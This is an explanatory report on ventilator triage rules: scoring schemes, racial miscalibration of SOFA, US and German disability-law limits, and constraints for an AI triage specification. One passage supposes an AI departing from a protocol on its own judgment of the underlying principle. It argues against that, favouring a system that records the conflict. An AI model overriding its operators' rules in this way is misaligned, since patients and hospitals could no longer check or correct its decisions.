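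The committee also uses the colours to decide whose ventilator to withdraw. If a red patient is waiting, it takes ventilators from blue patients first and then from yellow ones, drawing lots within each colour. It never takes one from a red patient. The aim is again to save lives, since a ventilator that is not helping one patient might help another. But the rule is based on improvement, and a patient can have a good outlook without improving. Someone whose score stays at 4 is classed as yellow at 48 hours and blue at 120. The Task Force itself cites a commentary on an earlier pilot study of a pandemic triage tool, in which patients who would have lost treatment after 120 hours under the tool had substantial survival rates when treatment continued.

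New York adapted its protocol from one written in Ontario. During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, Bellevue Hospital in New York City expected to lose power within two hours. A committee used an adapted version of the Ontario protocol to choose the six intensive care patients who would get electricity from a backup generator.

### Points for lives, years and fairness

In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (2020), published with their policy, White and Lo objected to exclusion lists. They argued that some existing lists considered long-term prognosis only for patients with a few diseases. They also argued that such lists imply that some patients' lives are "not worth saving" and are too rigid for a shortage that comes and goes. Their alternative keeps all patients eligible and ranks them by points, with fewer points meaning higher priority. The number of ventilators available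 that day determines how far down the ranking patients receive one.

A year later, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) revised the scheme. The table compares the two versions and gives the principle behind each component.

| Component | White and Lo, 2020 | University of Pittsburgh, 2021 | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
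| Survival to hospital discharge | 1 to 4 points, for SOFA below 6, 6–8, 9–11, and 12 or more | 1 to 4 points, for a risk of death below 25%, 25–49%, 50–75%, and above 75% | Most lives |
| Other illnesses | 2 points for major conditions, 4 if death is likely within a year | 4 points if death is likely within a year | Most life-years (2020); near-term survival (2021) |
| Essential work | Fewer points, or a tie-breaker | 1 point off | Social usefulness, and repayment for taking risks |
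| Disadvantaged neighbourhood | No effect | 1 point off | Priority to the worst off |
| Age | Tie-breaker, using four age bands | Tie-breaker, if the age difference is significant | Youngest first |
| Chance | Last tie-breaker | Last tie-breaker | Equal lottery |

Adding points for different principles sets their weight relative to each other. In the 2020 version, a major condition such as moderate dementia adds 2 points, as does a rise in SOFA score from below 6 to between 9 and 11. In Miller and colleagues' data, the hospital death rate was about 4 percent in the lower SOFA band and 24 percent in the higher one. White and Lo do not derive this weighting, and they note that other ways of assigning the points would probably be reasonable.

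Grouping scores can matter as much, though it looks like an administrative choice. White and Lo let hospitals use the full scale from 1 to 8 or group it into three colours, with 1 to 3 points counting as red. Suppose two patients who don't work in health care need the last ventilator. One is 41 and has 1 point, and the other is 40 and has 3. On the full scale, the 41-year-old gets it. With colours, both are red, and age breaks the tie before the raw score does. The 40-year-old then gets the ventilator because the first age band ends at 40.

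The 2021 version dropped long-term life expectancy, so a patient with 3 years left ranks the same as one with 30. It also removed the lists of example conditions, because clinicians might apply them as blanket judgments. Clinicians instead assess each patient's one-year prognosis individually, which is fairer to unusual patients but harder to check.

If none of the four patients in the ventilator example is an essential worker or lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, the 2021 scale gives 1 point to B, who has a 20 percent risk of death with the ventilator. D, at 40 percent, gets 2 points, and A and C, at 50 and 60 percent, get 3 each. B has the lowest score and gets the ventilator, as under the most-lives rule.

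If D lives in one of the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, D's score falls to 1 point, which ties with B, and D wins the tie because D is 25 and B is 70. Switching from B to D lowers the expected number of lives saved by 0.15. If B lives in such a neighbourhood too, the policy is ambiguous. Taking a point off each leaves B with 0 and D with 1, so B wins. But the University of Pittsburgh also gives the range of total scores as 1 to 8. If 1 is a floor, B stays at 1, the two still tie, and D wins on age. Two programmers could therefore follow the same policy and build tools that choose different patients.

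### Running the rules on past patients

*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied the New York guideline and White and Lo's original points to 40,439 intensive care admissions at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. All the patients had received a ventilator, so the study could measure how many of the lowest-priority patients had survived with one.

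| | New York | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the lowest priority group | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Share of all ventilator hours that this group used | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| Share of this group that survived to leave hospital | 39% | 56% |

The two guidelines mostly assigned the lowest priority to different patients. Only 655 admissions, 1.6 percent of the total, had the lowest priority under both. Two unrelated rules with groups of these sizes would have overlapped in about 155 cases, so the agreement was better than chance but still poor. New York's guideline gave the lowest priority to 1,434 admissions that White and Lo's points put in the highest group.

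Those 1,434 cases must come from New York's exclusion list, because a SOFA score above 11 earns 4 points under White and Lo's scheme, which is already too many for the top group. Most exclusions in the study were for cardiac arrest. White and Lo expect doctors to withhold intensive care from patients with an unresponsive cardiac arrest before any scoring, as they ordinarily would. A database study cannot easily reproduce that judgment, so it may exaggerate how much two hospitals using these guidelines would differ.

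New York's lowest group was sicker, which fits its aim. White and Lo also wanted to save life-years, which survival to discharge does not measure. Still, more than half of the patients in their lowest group left hospital alive. These figures don't show how much the ventilator helped, because nobody knows how many of these patients would have survived without one.

The results depended on when staff took the measurements. Wunsch and colleagues first calculated SOFA from the earliest readings in the first 24 hours, then from the worst readings in that period. The score changed for 60 percent of admissions, and New York's lowest-priority group grew from 8.9 to 11.3 percent. Reassessment had a larger effect. Of the patients still in intensive care at 120 hours who did not already have the lowest priority, 28 percent would have dropped to it. The study used patients from before COVID-19 and had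 to approximate some diagnoses, so the percentages would differ in another emergency.

### Equal scores, unequal risks

A score is well calibrated across groups if patients with the same score face the same risk, whichever group they belong to. Miller and colleagues found that SOFA is not well calibrated across Black and White patients. In the top tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7 percent of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8 percent of White patients' stays. Within the same hospital, the odds of death in that tier were 35 percent lower for Black patients, so SOFA overestimates their risk. The kidney component is one likely source, because Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with equivalent kidney function.

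Counting the patients in each tier would hardly have revealed the problem. The median score was 4 in both groups, and the top tier held 67 percent of Black patients' stays and 68 percent of White patients'. Using the same database, Wunsch and colleagues found that New York's lowest group did not contain a disproportionate number of Black patients. Both results can be true because a rule can select equal shares of two groups while applying a stricter risk standard to one.

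To estimate how many patients this affects, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed for those who qualified for care to have the same hospital-adjusted mortality as the White patients who qualified. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets care, the change would give Black patients care in another 2,601 of 16,688 stays (15.6 percent). In a mild shortage, when only the bottom tier goes without, it would give them care in 379 of their 669 stays in that tier.

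These numbers may overstate how many individuals the score misplaces. Two groups of qualifying patients can have the same average risk but different risks at the cut-off. Among patients with scores from 6 to 8, Black patients died in 10.9 percent of stays and White patients in 12.4 percent. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that a Black patient scoring 7 was as likely to survive as a White patient scoring 5.

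Studies of COVID-19 patients suggest the same. Tolchin and colleagues studied 2,320 patients and found that 20 percent of Black patients reached a SOFA score of 6 or more in the first day, compared with 14 percent of White and 11 percent of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, insurance and other illnesses, Black patients' odds of such a score were still 49 percent higher than White patients'. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black COVID-19 patients but no significant difference in hospital deaths, as expected if the score exaggerates their risk. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, hospital staff scored 498 intensive care patients in advance during a real surge. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to be placed in the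 lowest priority group.

*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* analysed 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 hospitals during the pandemic and found that each extra decade of age raised the risk of death by the same amount as 2.6 SOFA points. A score that ignores age therefore overestimates risk for the young and underestimates it for the old. The Black patients in the data of Miller and colleagues were on average nearly eight years younger than the White patients, a gap equivalent to about 2 SOFA points. Age may thus explain much of the miscalibration, though probably not all. A small difference remained when Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and disparities remained when the researchers in the 22-hospital study added age to the score.

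New York's Task Force refused to use old age as a criterion because it considered doing so discriminatory. Its protocol therefore omits information that would help save more lives. That is a defensible compromise between two principles, but readers can't see it if the guideline states only the goal of saving the most lives.

### Correcting for the error and for disadvantage

The most direct repair is a better severity score. The University of Pittsburgh suggests LAPS2 as more accurate than SOFA and better calibrated for racial minorities. But some alternatives don't help. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that APACHE IVa and OASIS, like SOFA, overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, particularly among Black and Hispanic patients. A hospital that switched to SOFA-2, the 2025 revision, would have to reset its bands, because a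 12 on the new scale may carry a different risk from a 12 on the old one.

Separate cut-offs for Black patients would address the measured error, but the University of Pittsburgh cites major legal and political barriers to using race. It bases its one-point deduction on the patient's address instead. The Area Deprivation Index rates neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people from 1 to 10, using 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing. Staff can look up an address in under a minute, and patients from areas rated 8 or higher get the deduction.

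The policy gives two reasons for the deduction. Poor and minority patients often arrive sicker because of unjust living conditions, and risk scores overestimate deaths among Black patients. Correcting an overestimate saves more lives, but if a lifetime of poverty really has made a patient less likely to survive, the deduction gives up some expected lives to favour someone who is badly off. An address is also a poor guide to whose risk has been overestimated. A Black patient in a prosperous suburb gets no correction for a misleading creatinine reading, while a White patient in a poor district gets a point off without having been misjudged on account of race. The deduction makes better sense as priority to the worst off, but it is still blunt. It can offset an entire 25-point band of risk or, for a patient already ahead, change nothing.

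Miller and colleagues describe reserve systems as another remedy. A hospital with ten ventilators might set aside three for patients from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each group. The reserve fixes in advance how much the hospital will do for disadvantaged patients, whereas the effect of a point deduction depends on who needs care that day.

A weighted lottery, the method that Pittsburgh hospitals used for scarce COVID-19 drugs, changes the odds instead of the ranking. Invented numbers show how it can work when patients arrive one at a time. A hospital has 20 courses of a drug and expects 80 eligible patients, 20 of them from disadvantaged areas. It decides that those 20 should have one and a half times the chance of the other 60. If *p* is the ordinary chance, the expected use must match the supply:

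- 60*p* + 20 × 1.5*p* = 20, so *p* = 22 percent, and patients from disadvantaged areas have a 33 percent chance

When a patient arrives, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns the drug if the number is below that patient's chance, so nobody has to wait for a joint draw. But if the forecast of 80 patients is wrong, the drug will run out early or sit unused. An auditor can check the weights, the forecast and the random numbers separately, which is easier than checking whether a committee gave disadvantage the right weight in each case.

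### When an AI follows the protocol exactly

An AI system can apply a protocol perfectly and still fail to follow the principle behind it. In the earlier variant where B has a 50 percent chance of surviving without the ventilator, a hospital that wants to save the most lives should treat D. But the Pittsburgh scale is based only on B's risk of death with treatment, which is still 20 percent, so B keeps 1 point and gets the ventilator. Testers would mark the AI's choice of B correct if they took their answers from the protocol, but wrong if they took them from the principle.

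A test of such a system therefore needs cases where the protocol and the principle conflict, and its designers must decide beforehand which the system should follow. Existing policies are clear about human staff. White and Lo tell triage officers not to use principles or beliefs from outside the document, and they allow appeals against a first decision only for errors in applying the score or the tie-breakers. There are good reasons to hold an AI to the same rule. If it could depart from the score whenever it judged that the principle required it, patients could no longer check their own result, and the hospital could not easily tell a justified exception from a mistake. The system could still record the conflict, for instance by noting that D would probably gain more than B.

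The people who wrote the protocol would then be responsible for correcting the score. The Task Force wanted hospitals to collect data during a pandemic and revise the rules as evidence came in, and the University of Pittsburgh asks an outside team to review triage outcomes for unintended disparities. That review can catch an error like SOFA's only if the records include each patient's score, the triage decision and whether the patient survived. Even complete records cannot show whether a patient who was refused a ventilator would have survived with one.

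## Checking the principle against disability discrimination law

An AI system that follows a triage protocol exactly will carry out any unlawful clause in it. In the United States, the clauses most open to challenge are those that count a disability against a patient. Three federal statutes apply to them. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers organisations that receive federal money, which nearly every hospital does. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments as well as private hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers federally funded health programmes and also forbids discrimination by race, sex and age. Wolf and Hensel (2011), in *Valuing lives*, note that the ADA and the Rehabilitation Act have no provision for waiving them in an emergency.

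### The complaints of 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, disability groups filed complaints about state triage protocols with the Office for Civil Rights, the branch of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces these laws. The Arc, a national organisation for people with intellectual disabilities, counts nearly a dozen such complaints.

On 23 March 2020, Disability Rights Washington (2020) and its partners filed a complaint about two documents. Washington's state guidance advised triage teams to weigh a patient's "baseline functional status", which covered declines in energy, physical ability, thinking and overall health. It suggested that teams consider outpatient or palliative care for hospital patients with such declines. The University of Washington Medical Center's policy aimed to maximise survival, but added that staff might interpret this as "healthy, long-term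 survival", which would favour young, healthy patients. The complaint describes a 28-year-old with cystic fibrosis, whom it calls Rose. Her breathing capacity was above the 70th percentile of the general population and she had never needed a hospital stay, but a triage officer who knew only her diagnosis might expect failing lungs and death by 30.

State officials conceded part of the case within days. *Clearing Up Confusions About Healthcare Rationing* (Washington State Developmental Disabilities Council, 2020) includes minutes of a call on 31 March. According to the minutes, the drafting committees had started with a "frailty score", disliked the word, and borrowed "baseline functional status" from a Canadian document because it sounded more neutral. The criterion stayed much the same under the new name. A health official agreed that it needed changing and could not say why "cognition"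 was on the worksheet.

Washington State Department of Health's *Triage Teams Operational Guidebook* (2021) replaced the clause with a narrower test of whether the patient will survive to hospital discharge. Staff may record a patient's medical history only if it includes severe or end-stage disease that affects survival to discharge, and they must leave out any disability that doesn't affect it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Disability Rights Washington Against Washington State Department of Health* lists the complaint as ongoing and records no relief, so the state seems to have made these changes without a formal ruling.

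Alabama's 2010 criteria described people with "severe or profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia" as "unlikely candidates" for a ventilator (Pietrini, Lavazza and Farina, 2022, *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts*). The state had published new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some of its websites, and it was unclear whether they still applied. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed to remove them and to avoid similar provisions, including age cut-offs, in future. An AI tool that looks up protocols online could find a withdrawn document and treat it as current.

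Pennsylvania's guidelines listed impairments that lowered a patient's priority score, and the complainants objected that staff would apply the list without assessing the individual. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that the state removed the automatic penalties and required individual assessments. White and Lo had argued for points over exclusions because points keep everyone eligible. The Pennsylvania case suggests that keeping everyone eligible does not protect a protocol from a civil rights complaint if it assigns points by diagnosis.

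Tennessee made the widest changes. Its plan had excluded people with conditions such as advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer and dementia. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) reports that the state dropped those exclusions and removed long-term life expectancy as a factor. The state also stopped counting extra treatment time that a patient needs because of age or disability, allowed adjustments to its survival score, and protected ventilators that patients bring from home. *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, calls Tennessee the first state to explicitly remove long-term survival as a factor. Utah later settled a similar complaint, and Arizona adopted standards with no categorical exclusions in 2021, according to the Bazelon Center (2021),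 a disability law group.

*No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020) describes a complaint by Disability Rights New York that New York's 2015 guideline did not tell hospitals to disregard disability. The group argued that without that instruction, biased staff would put disabled people into disqualifying categories even when their conditions did not affect short-term survival. The state did not revise the guideline in response. Governor Andrew Cuomo said that there was "no protocol", and a health department spokesperson denied having guidelines at all.

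These settlements are weak precedents because HHS closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania and Tennessee cases without a finding of liability. They show what changes the agency wanted, but a judge might not have ordered the same ones. HHS also warned that it could still act against a Pennsylvania hospital that applied the revised policy in a discriminatory way. Using an AI system that applies a lawful policy unequally could therefore still be unlawful.

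### Individual assessment, modification and unequal effects

The law defines disability broadly, as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, a record of such an impairment, or being regarded as having one. Many intensive care patients meet that definition. The statutes cannot sensibly require a hospital to ignore every impairment, so the dispute is over how the hospital may consider an impairment in triage decisions.

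The complainants in Washington relied first on the duty of individual assessment, citing the Supreme Court cases *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987) and *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998). Under this duty, a hospital must judge a patient on current objective evidence, not on assumptions about the patient's condition. In guidance from February 2022, HHS applied the duty to crisis standards, where the question is whether treatment is likely to work for the individual patient.

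It is unclear what that duty requires of a statistical model, which always predicts one person's outcome from other people's. A model that had Rose's lung tests might assess her more individually than a hurried triage officer would, but with only a diagnosis code it would reproduce the assumption she feared. A sensible specification would require the model to use the patient's own measurements wherever they exist and to flag any prediction that relies mainly on a diagnosis.

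The duty of reasonable modification requires a hospital to adjust its procedures when a disabled patient needs the change to have an equal opportunity to benefit, unless the change would alter the basic nature of the hospital's programme or impose an undue burden. This duty can require treating patients differently. HHS gives the example of allowing a disabled patient more time on a ventilator before staff decide whether it is working. A triage program that applies the 48-hour check identically to everyone could therefore be unlawful.

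Disparate impact is the most uncertain legal ground. It occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others, even if unintentionally. Federal regulations forbid eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless they are necessary for the service. HHS applies that test to triage tools.

Courts have been more cautious. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), disabled people challenged Tennessee's plan to cut Medicaid hospital cover from 20 days a year to 14. Among Medicaid patients who had used hospitals, 27.4 percent of disabled patients had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8 percent of others. The Supreme Court assumed that Section 504 reaches some unintended effects, but upheld the limit because disabled people would still have meaningful access to the same 14 days. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held that Section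 504 does not cover disparate impact at all, though other appeals courts disagree.

A hospital still has these duties when it buys its triage system from someone else. The ADA regulations that the Washington complaint cites cover discrimination through "contractual, licensing, or other arrangements".

### Diagnosis and quality of life

The law is clearest on targets that treat a disabled life as worth less. HHS forbids hospitals to allocate care by a patient's expected quality of life or supposed value to society, whether the disability existed before treatment or would result from it. Wolf and Hensel explain that calling the judgment medical does not help, because people without disabilities systematically underrate life with one. The quality weight that cut patient D's 9 life-years to 7.65 in the ventilator example is the kind of discount the law forbids, so a hospital could not lawfully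 use a model that maximises quality-adjusted life-years to put D behind someone else.

The law is nearly as clear on exclusion by diagnosis. HHS objects to any rule that denies critical care solely because of a type of disability, if treatment would not be futile for people with that disability. Such rules were common. Pietrini and colleagues cite a review that found ventilator guidelines in 26 states, 11 of which recommended excluding some adults. Of those 11, eight listed severe, irreversible neurological conditions and three listed severe dementia.

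This does not make every exclusion unlawful. New York's exclusion for cardiac arrest that does not respond to treatment concerns imminent death, and Wolf and Hensel consider evidence-based exclusions of this kind consistent with the law. Broad labels are harder to justify. Wolf and Hensel observe that "severe cognitive impairment" could cover Down's syndrome, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which have very different short-term prognoses.

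A youngest-first target raises a related legal problem. HHS objected to "blunt" age cut-offs in Alabama. However, the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) notes that HHS's general guidance allows clinicians to consider age as one clinical factor in an individual assessment. Using age to predict survival is therefore legally safer than using it to decide who deserves more years.

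### How far ahead a prognosis may look

The usual defence of allocating by prognosis is that a ventilator should go to someone it can save. HHS accepts this argument for short-term survival, so a hospital may give lower priority to a patient who will probably die soon even with aggressive treatment, as long as it treats patients without disabilities the same way. HHS gives the example of a patient with multiple organ failure whom doctors do not expect to survive to discharge.

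HHS rejects long-term life expectancy as a criterion. It argues that distant survival is hard to predict, has little to do with whether the scarce treatment works, and is unnecessary for handling a temporary shortage. On this reading, a hospital could not give A the ventilator on the ground that D's disability leaves D only 20 more years. The argument is weaker against someone who openly wants to maximise life-years, because that aim depends on distant survival. HHS in effect bars a crisis protocol from pursuing that aim when doing so screens out disabled people.

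The limit on how far past discharge hospitals may consider a patient's survival is vague. HHS permits a hospital to consider a condition that would prevent survival to discharge "or shortly thereafter", and Tennessee's revised plan refers to imminent mortality. But Washington's form still includes a question about whether, before the present illness began, doctors expected the patient to die within six months. The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 policy adds four points if death is likely within a year. Advocates draw the line close to discharge. In a letter published by the American Association of Kidney Patients (AAKP, 2020), they argued that considering any prognosis beyond short-term survival discriminates against disabled and older people.

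Even survival to discharge leaves a hard question. Suppose X and Y have the same pneumonia and will both die without the one available ventilator. X has an 80 percent chance of survival with it, while Y has a 60 percent chance because a long-standing disability has weakened Y's breathing muscles. The most-lives principle favours X, and so does the Pittsburgh scale, which gives X one point and Y two.

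HHS's guidance does not clearly settle this case. It accepts a high likelihood of death as a reason for lower priority, but Y is more likely to live than die. It also advises against basing the decision on a pre-existing disability unless the disability would prevent the treatment from working or the patient from surviving. On a strict reading, X and Y should draw lots. A defender of the scale can answer that it assesses each patient individually, using objective evidence about the present illness. Over 100 such pairs, drawing lots saves about 70 people, while always treating X saves 80. Some of the people saved by a survival ranking will themselves be disabled.

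The advocates behind the Washington complaint would let a hospital consider survival only if the evidence clearly indicates that the patient will die in the very short term with or without treatment. They distrust finer predictions because doctors often view disability negatively. They cite a study in which a quarter of medical practices refused an appointment to a patient who used a wheelchair. They add that disabled people may arrive in worse health because they were denied care in the past.

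A model that was accurate for disabled patients would address the worry about stereotypes, but the poor outcomes it correctly predicted could still result from earlier neglect. Whether triage should compensate for that neglect is a question about giving priority to the worst off, and the disability statutes have not usually been used to settle it.

### Time, baseline scores and personal ventilators

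Considering how long each patient will need a ventilator can save more lives, but some people need one longer because of a disability. Caraccio and colleagues cite a survey in which 38.5 percent of hospital protocols took resource conservation into account. HHS holds that a hospital may not refuse a disabled patient because they would need more resources, and Tennessee's settlement applies the same idea to deciding which patients get priority.

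Wolf and Hensel took a less definite view in 2011. They thought that evidence-based limits on duration could be lawful, and that a disabled patient's argument for more time weakens as the extra time grows. *Choate* also gives a hospital some support for a uniform limit. Tennessee's wording may leave room to count duration in some cases, since it bars doing so "on the basis of age or disability" but does not mention extra time due to the acute illness alone. An AI system would have to separate extra time due to the illness from extra time due to a disability, perhaps by estimating how long the patient would need without the disability. That estimate may be unreliable for rare conditions.

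A disability can also add points to a severity score without making the patient any sicker. HHS's example is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives lower scores to someone who cannot speak clearly or obey a command to move. A patient with cerebral palsy may be fully alert but unable to do either, and a clinician might score them 4 for eye opening, 2 for speech and 5 for movement, a total of 11 out of 15. That adds 2 SOFA points. If the other organs contribute 6, the SOFA total is 8, which puts the patient in New York's yellow group. Without the disability, the same acute illness would score 6 and the patient would be in the red group.

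One possible correction is:

- adjusted score = measured score − points the patient has when well, if those points do not reflect a higher risk of death from the present illness

The condition at the end plainly holds for unclear speech, but it may not hold for kidney failure. A patient on long-term dialysis may always score 4 for the kidneys, but kidney failure might also worsen the odds of surviving pneumonia, so subtracting all four points could hide a risk. Wolf and Hensel thought SOFA generally acceptable because it measures organ function and not disability itself. HHS's later guidance still requires adjustment where a disability distorts the score. To make that adjustment, a program needs the patient's usual readings. An explicit list of permitted corrections is easier to audit than an instruction to "adjust for disability".

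Long-term ventilator users have reason to fear the opposite error, in which staff treat their normal state as a failure to improve. New York's guideline exempts them from triage in chronic care but not if they enter an acute hospital. The New York Times' *U.S. Civil Rights Office Rejects Rationing Medical Care Based on Disability, Age* (2020) reported that such patients could lose their ventilators on admission. A patient can lose the ventilator at New York's 120-hour check because of an unchanged low score, but for someone who has used a ventilator for ten years, that score may simply mean good health.

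DREDF (2020) and other advocates say that hospitals must not reallocate a patient's personal ventilator, and Tennessee agreed. Even under a principle of saving the most lives, taking one would often be unjustified, because its owner would probably die without it. People might also avoid hospital if they could lose their ventilator by being admitted. In software, the simplest protection is to leave personal ventilators out of the inventory that the program may allocate.

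### The American rules at the end of 2026

In 2024, HHS turned several of these positions into a new Section 504 regulation. It forbids discrimination in medical treatment, including in the allocation or withdrawal of care. A hospital may not deny a disabled person treatment because of stereotypes, because the person might burden others, or because it considers the person's life less valuable. A separate provision bars value assessments that give less weight to extending a life because of disability. The regulation preserves professional judgment where a hospital has a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for refusing treatment, so both sides could cite the regulation in the case of X and Y.

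Seventeen states sued over the rule in September 2024. Their case, *Texas v. Kennedy*, ended in a judgment on 23 September 2026. According to DREDF, the court struck out the provisions on community integration, which favoured serving disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. HHS had joined the states in asking for that result. The rest of the 2024 rule survived, including the parts on medical treatment, but the court dismissed the states' other claims without prejudice, so the states can bring them again.

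How HHS will enforce the law is also uncertain. News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026) presents HHS's reversal as a retreat from enforcement. In another final rule that autumn, HHS removed gender dysphoria from Section 504's protection, which DREDF (2026) condemned. Neither change permits a hospital to ration ventilators by disability, but HHS might now be less receptive to a complaint than it was in 2020.

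HHS's 2024 rule under Section 1557 applies most directly to AI. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which include automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions. A language model used for triage would qualify, and so would a paper flowchart. The rule contains three duties:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
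- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties took effect in May 2025. A model that reads the whole medical record will almost certainly receive inputs of this kind, even without a field labelled "disability".

In October 2025, a federal court vacated the parts of the Section 1557 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity (IFEBP, *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs*, 2026). The ruling left in place the duties on decision tools as they apply to disability.

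Rules on race discrimination have diverged from those on disability. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines a final rule that ends HHS's use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A complaint that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk would now be harder to bring under Title VI if it relied only on unequal effects. The rule does not itself change the disability regulations.

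### Germany's duty to legislate

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by people with disabilities and serious illnesses who feared that doctors would pass them over in a pandemic. Under the German constitution, no one may be disadvantaged because of disability. The court held that parliament had violated this provision by making no rules to protect disabled people in triage. The main fault alleged in the New York complaint was also silence about disability.

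The court accepted a patient's chance of surviving the present illness as a criterion, but it was concerned about how doctors might apply it. German medical societies had already stated that disability was not a legitimate ground for refusing treatment, but their recommendations also treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor prognosis. The court saw a risk that doctors would treat disability as such a sign too. It left parliament to choose between substantive criteria, procedural safeguards and other measures.

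Parliament responded in 2022 with a new section of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by "current and short-term" probability of survival. They could count another illness only if it substantially reduced that probability. The statute ruled out disability, age, frailty, quality of life and longer-term life expectancy as criteria in their own right. Two experienced specialists had to agree on the decision, and if a patient had a disability, they had to consult someone with relevant expertise. Doctors also could not reallocate treatment from a patient who still needed and wanted it, a rule that New York's protocol would have broken.

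Emergency and intensive care doctors then challenged the statute, and in 2025 the Constitutional Court declared its triage rules void. The court found that the rules interfered with doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. It reasoned that federal power over infectious disease covers measures to fight the disease, but not the allocation of care when a disease overwhelms hospitals. Power over allocation belongs mainly to the German states.

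The 2025 ruling was about which legislature may act. It did not reject survival probability as a criterion or withdraw the 2021 finding that disabled people need protection. An AI developer could not treat the voided statute as binding, but the statute's list of excluded criteria is still a useful model for a specification and is more precise than most American protocols.

### Constraints for an AI specification

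The sample target from the ventilator example, which excluded disability and later life expectancy, avoids the clearest violations. It would still need corrections for misleading scores and a decision about cases like X and Y. The table separates duties firmly supported by American statutes or current regulations from those that rest mainly on HHS guidance, settlements or disputed case law.

| Constraint on the AI system | Status | What remains open |
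|---|---|---|
| Do not exclude or mark down a patient for a diagnosis alone | Settled | Which conditions make treatment futile |
| Do not use quality of life, social worth or disability-based discounts on life-years | Settled | Little |
| Assess each patient on current, objective evidence | Settled | When a statistical prediction counts as individual |
| Permit lower priority when death is very likely in the short term despite treatment | Settled | How likely, and how soon |
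| Do not rank patients by long-term life expectancy | Contested | HHS forbids it, but the settlements did not test this in court |
| Do not let a disability lower the rank of a patient who still has a fair chance of survival | Contested | Whether small differences in near-term survival may decide |
| Do not count extra ventilator time that a disability makes necessary | Contested | How much extra time a hospital must allow |
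| Make reasonable modifications to scores and treatment trials | Settled | Which points to remove, and when a change becomes an undue burden |
| Leave patients' personal ventilators out of the shared supply | Contested | Whether protection extends beyond states that have adopted it |
| Check for unequal effects on disabled patients and justify the criteria that cause them | Contested | Whether courts will enforce a claim about effects alone |
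| Identify and reduce discrimination risks in the tool itself | Settled while the Section 1557 rule stands | What counts as reasonable effort |

The check for unequal effects depends on records that hospitals may not keep. Washington's guidebook puts administrative data on a separate form that the triage team doesn't see when it reviews the clinical form. An AI system could use the same arrangement, taking only the clinical form as input and leaving the administrative form for auditors. But Washington's administrative form records race, sex, age, address and outcome, and has no field for disability. An auditor would need to add one before comparing the system's treatment of disabled patients with its treatment of everyone else.

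## Finding out what a model does before it is given a principle

Even a careful specification leaves gaps. New York's charts assign no colour to some improving patients, and HHS's guidance does not clearly settle the case of X and Y, the two pneumonia patients with different chances of survival. A committee would argue about such a case, but a language model will usually return an answer without debate. That answer reflects the model's default behaviour, which is what it decides when nobody has given it a principle. The default can also affect the answer when the instructions cover the case but the model follows them only partly. Chandak and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers' training gives models tendencies that a prompt cannot easily override.

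Testers also need a model's default behavior as a baseline. If a hospital tells a model to draw lots between equal patients and the model does so, it might have drawn lots anyway. Testers can find out only by also running the model without the instruction.

### Age, drinking and dependents

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave the patient's age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents. The researchers took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human participants and gave each model all 14 pairs 60 times.

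Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed from people, and from one another, in how they treated dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents. Each model's answers also varied far less than people's did. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice for a pair, while each model departed from its own usual choice in only 0.2 to 6 percent of answers.

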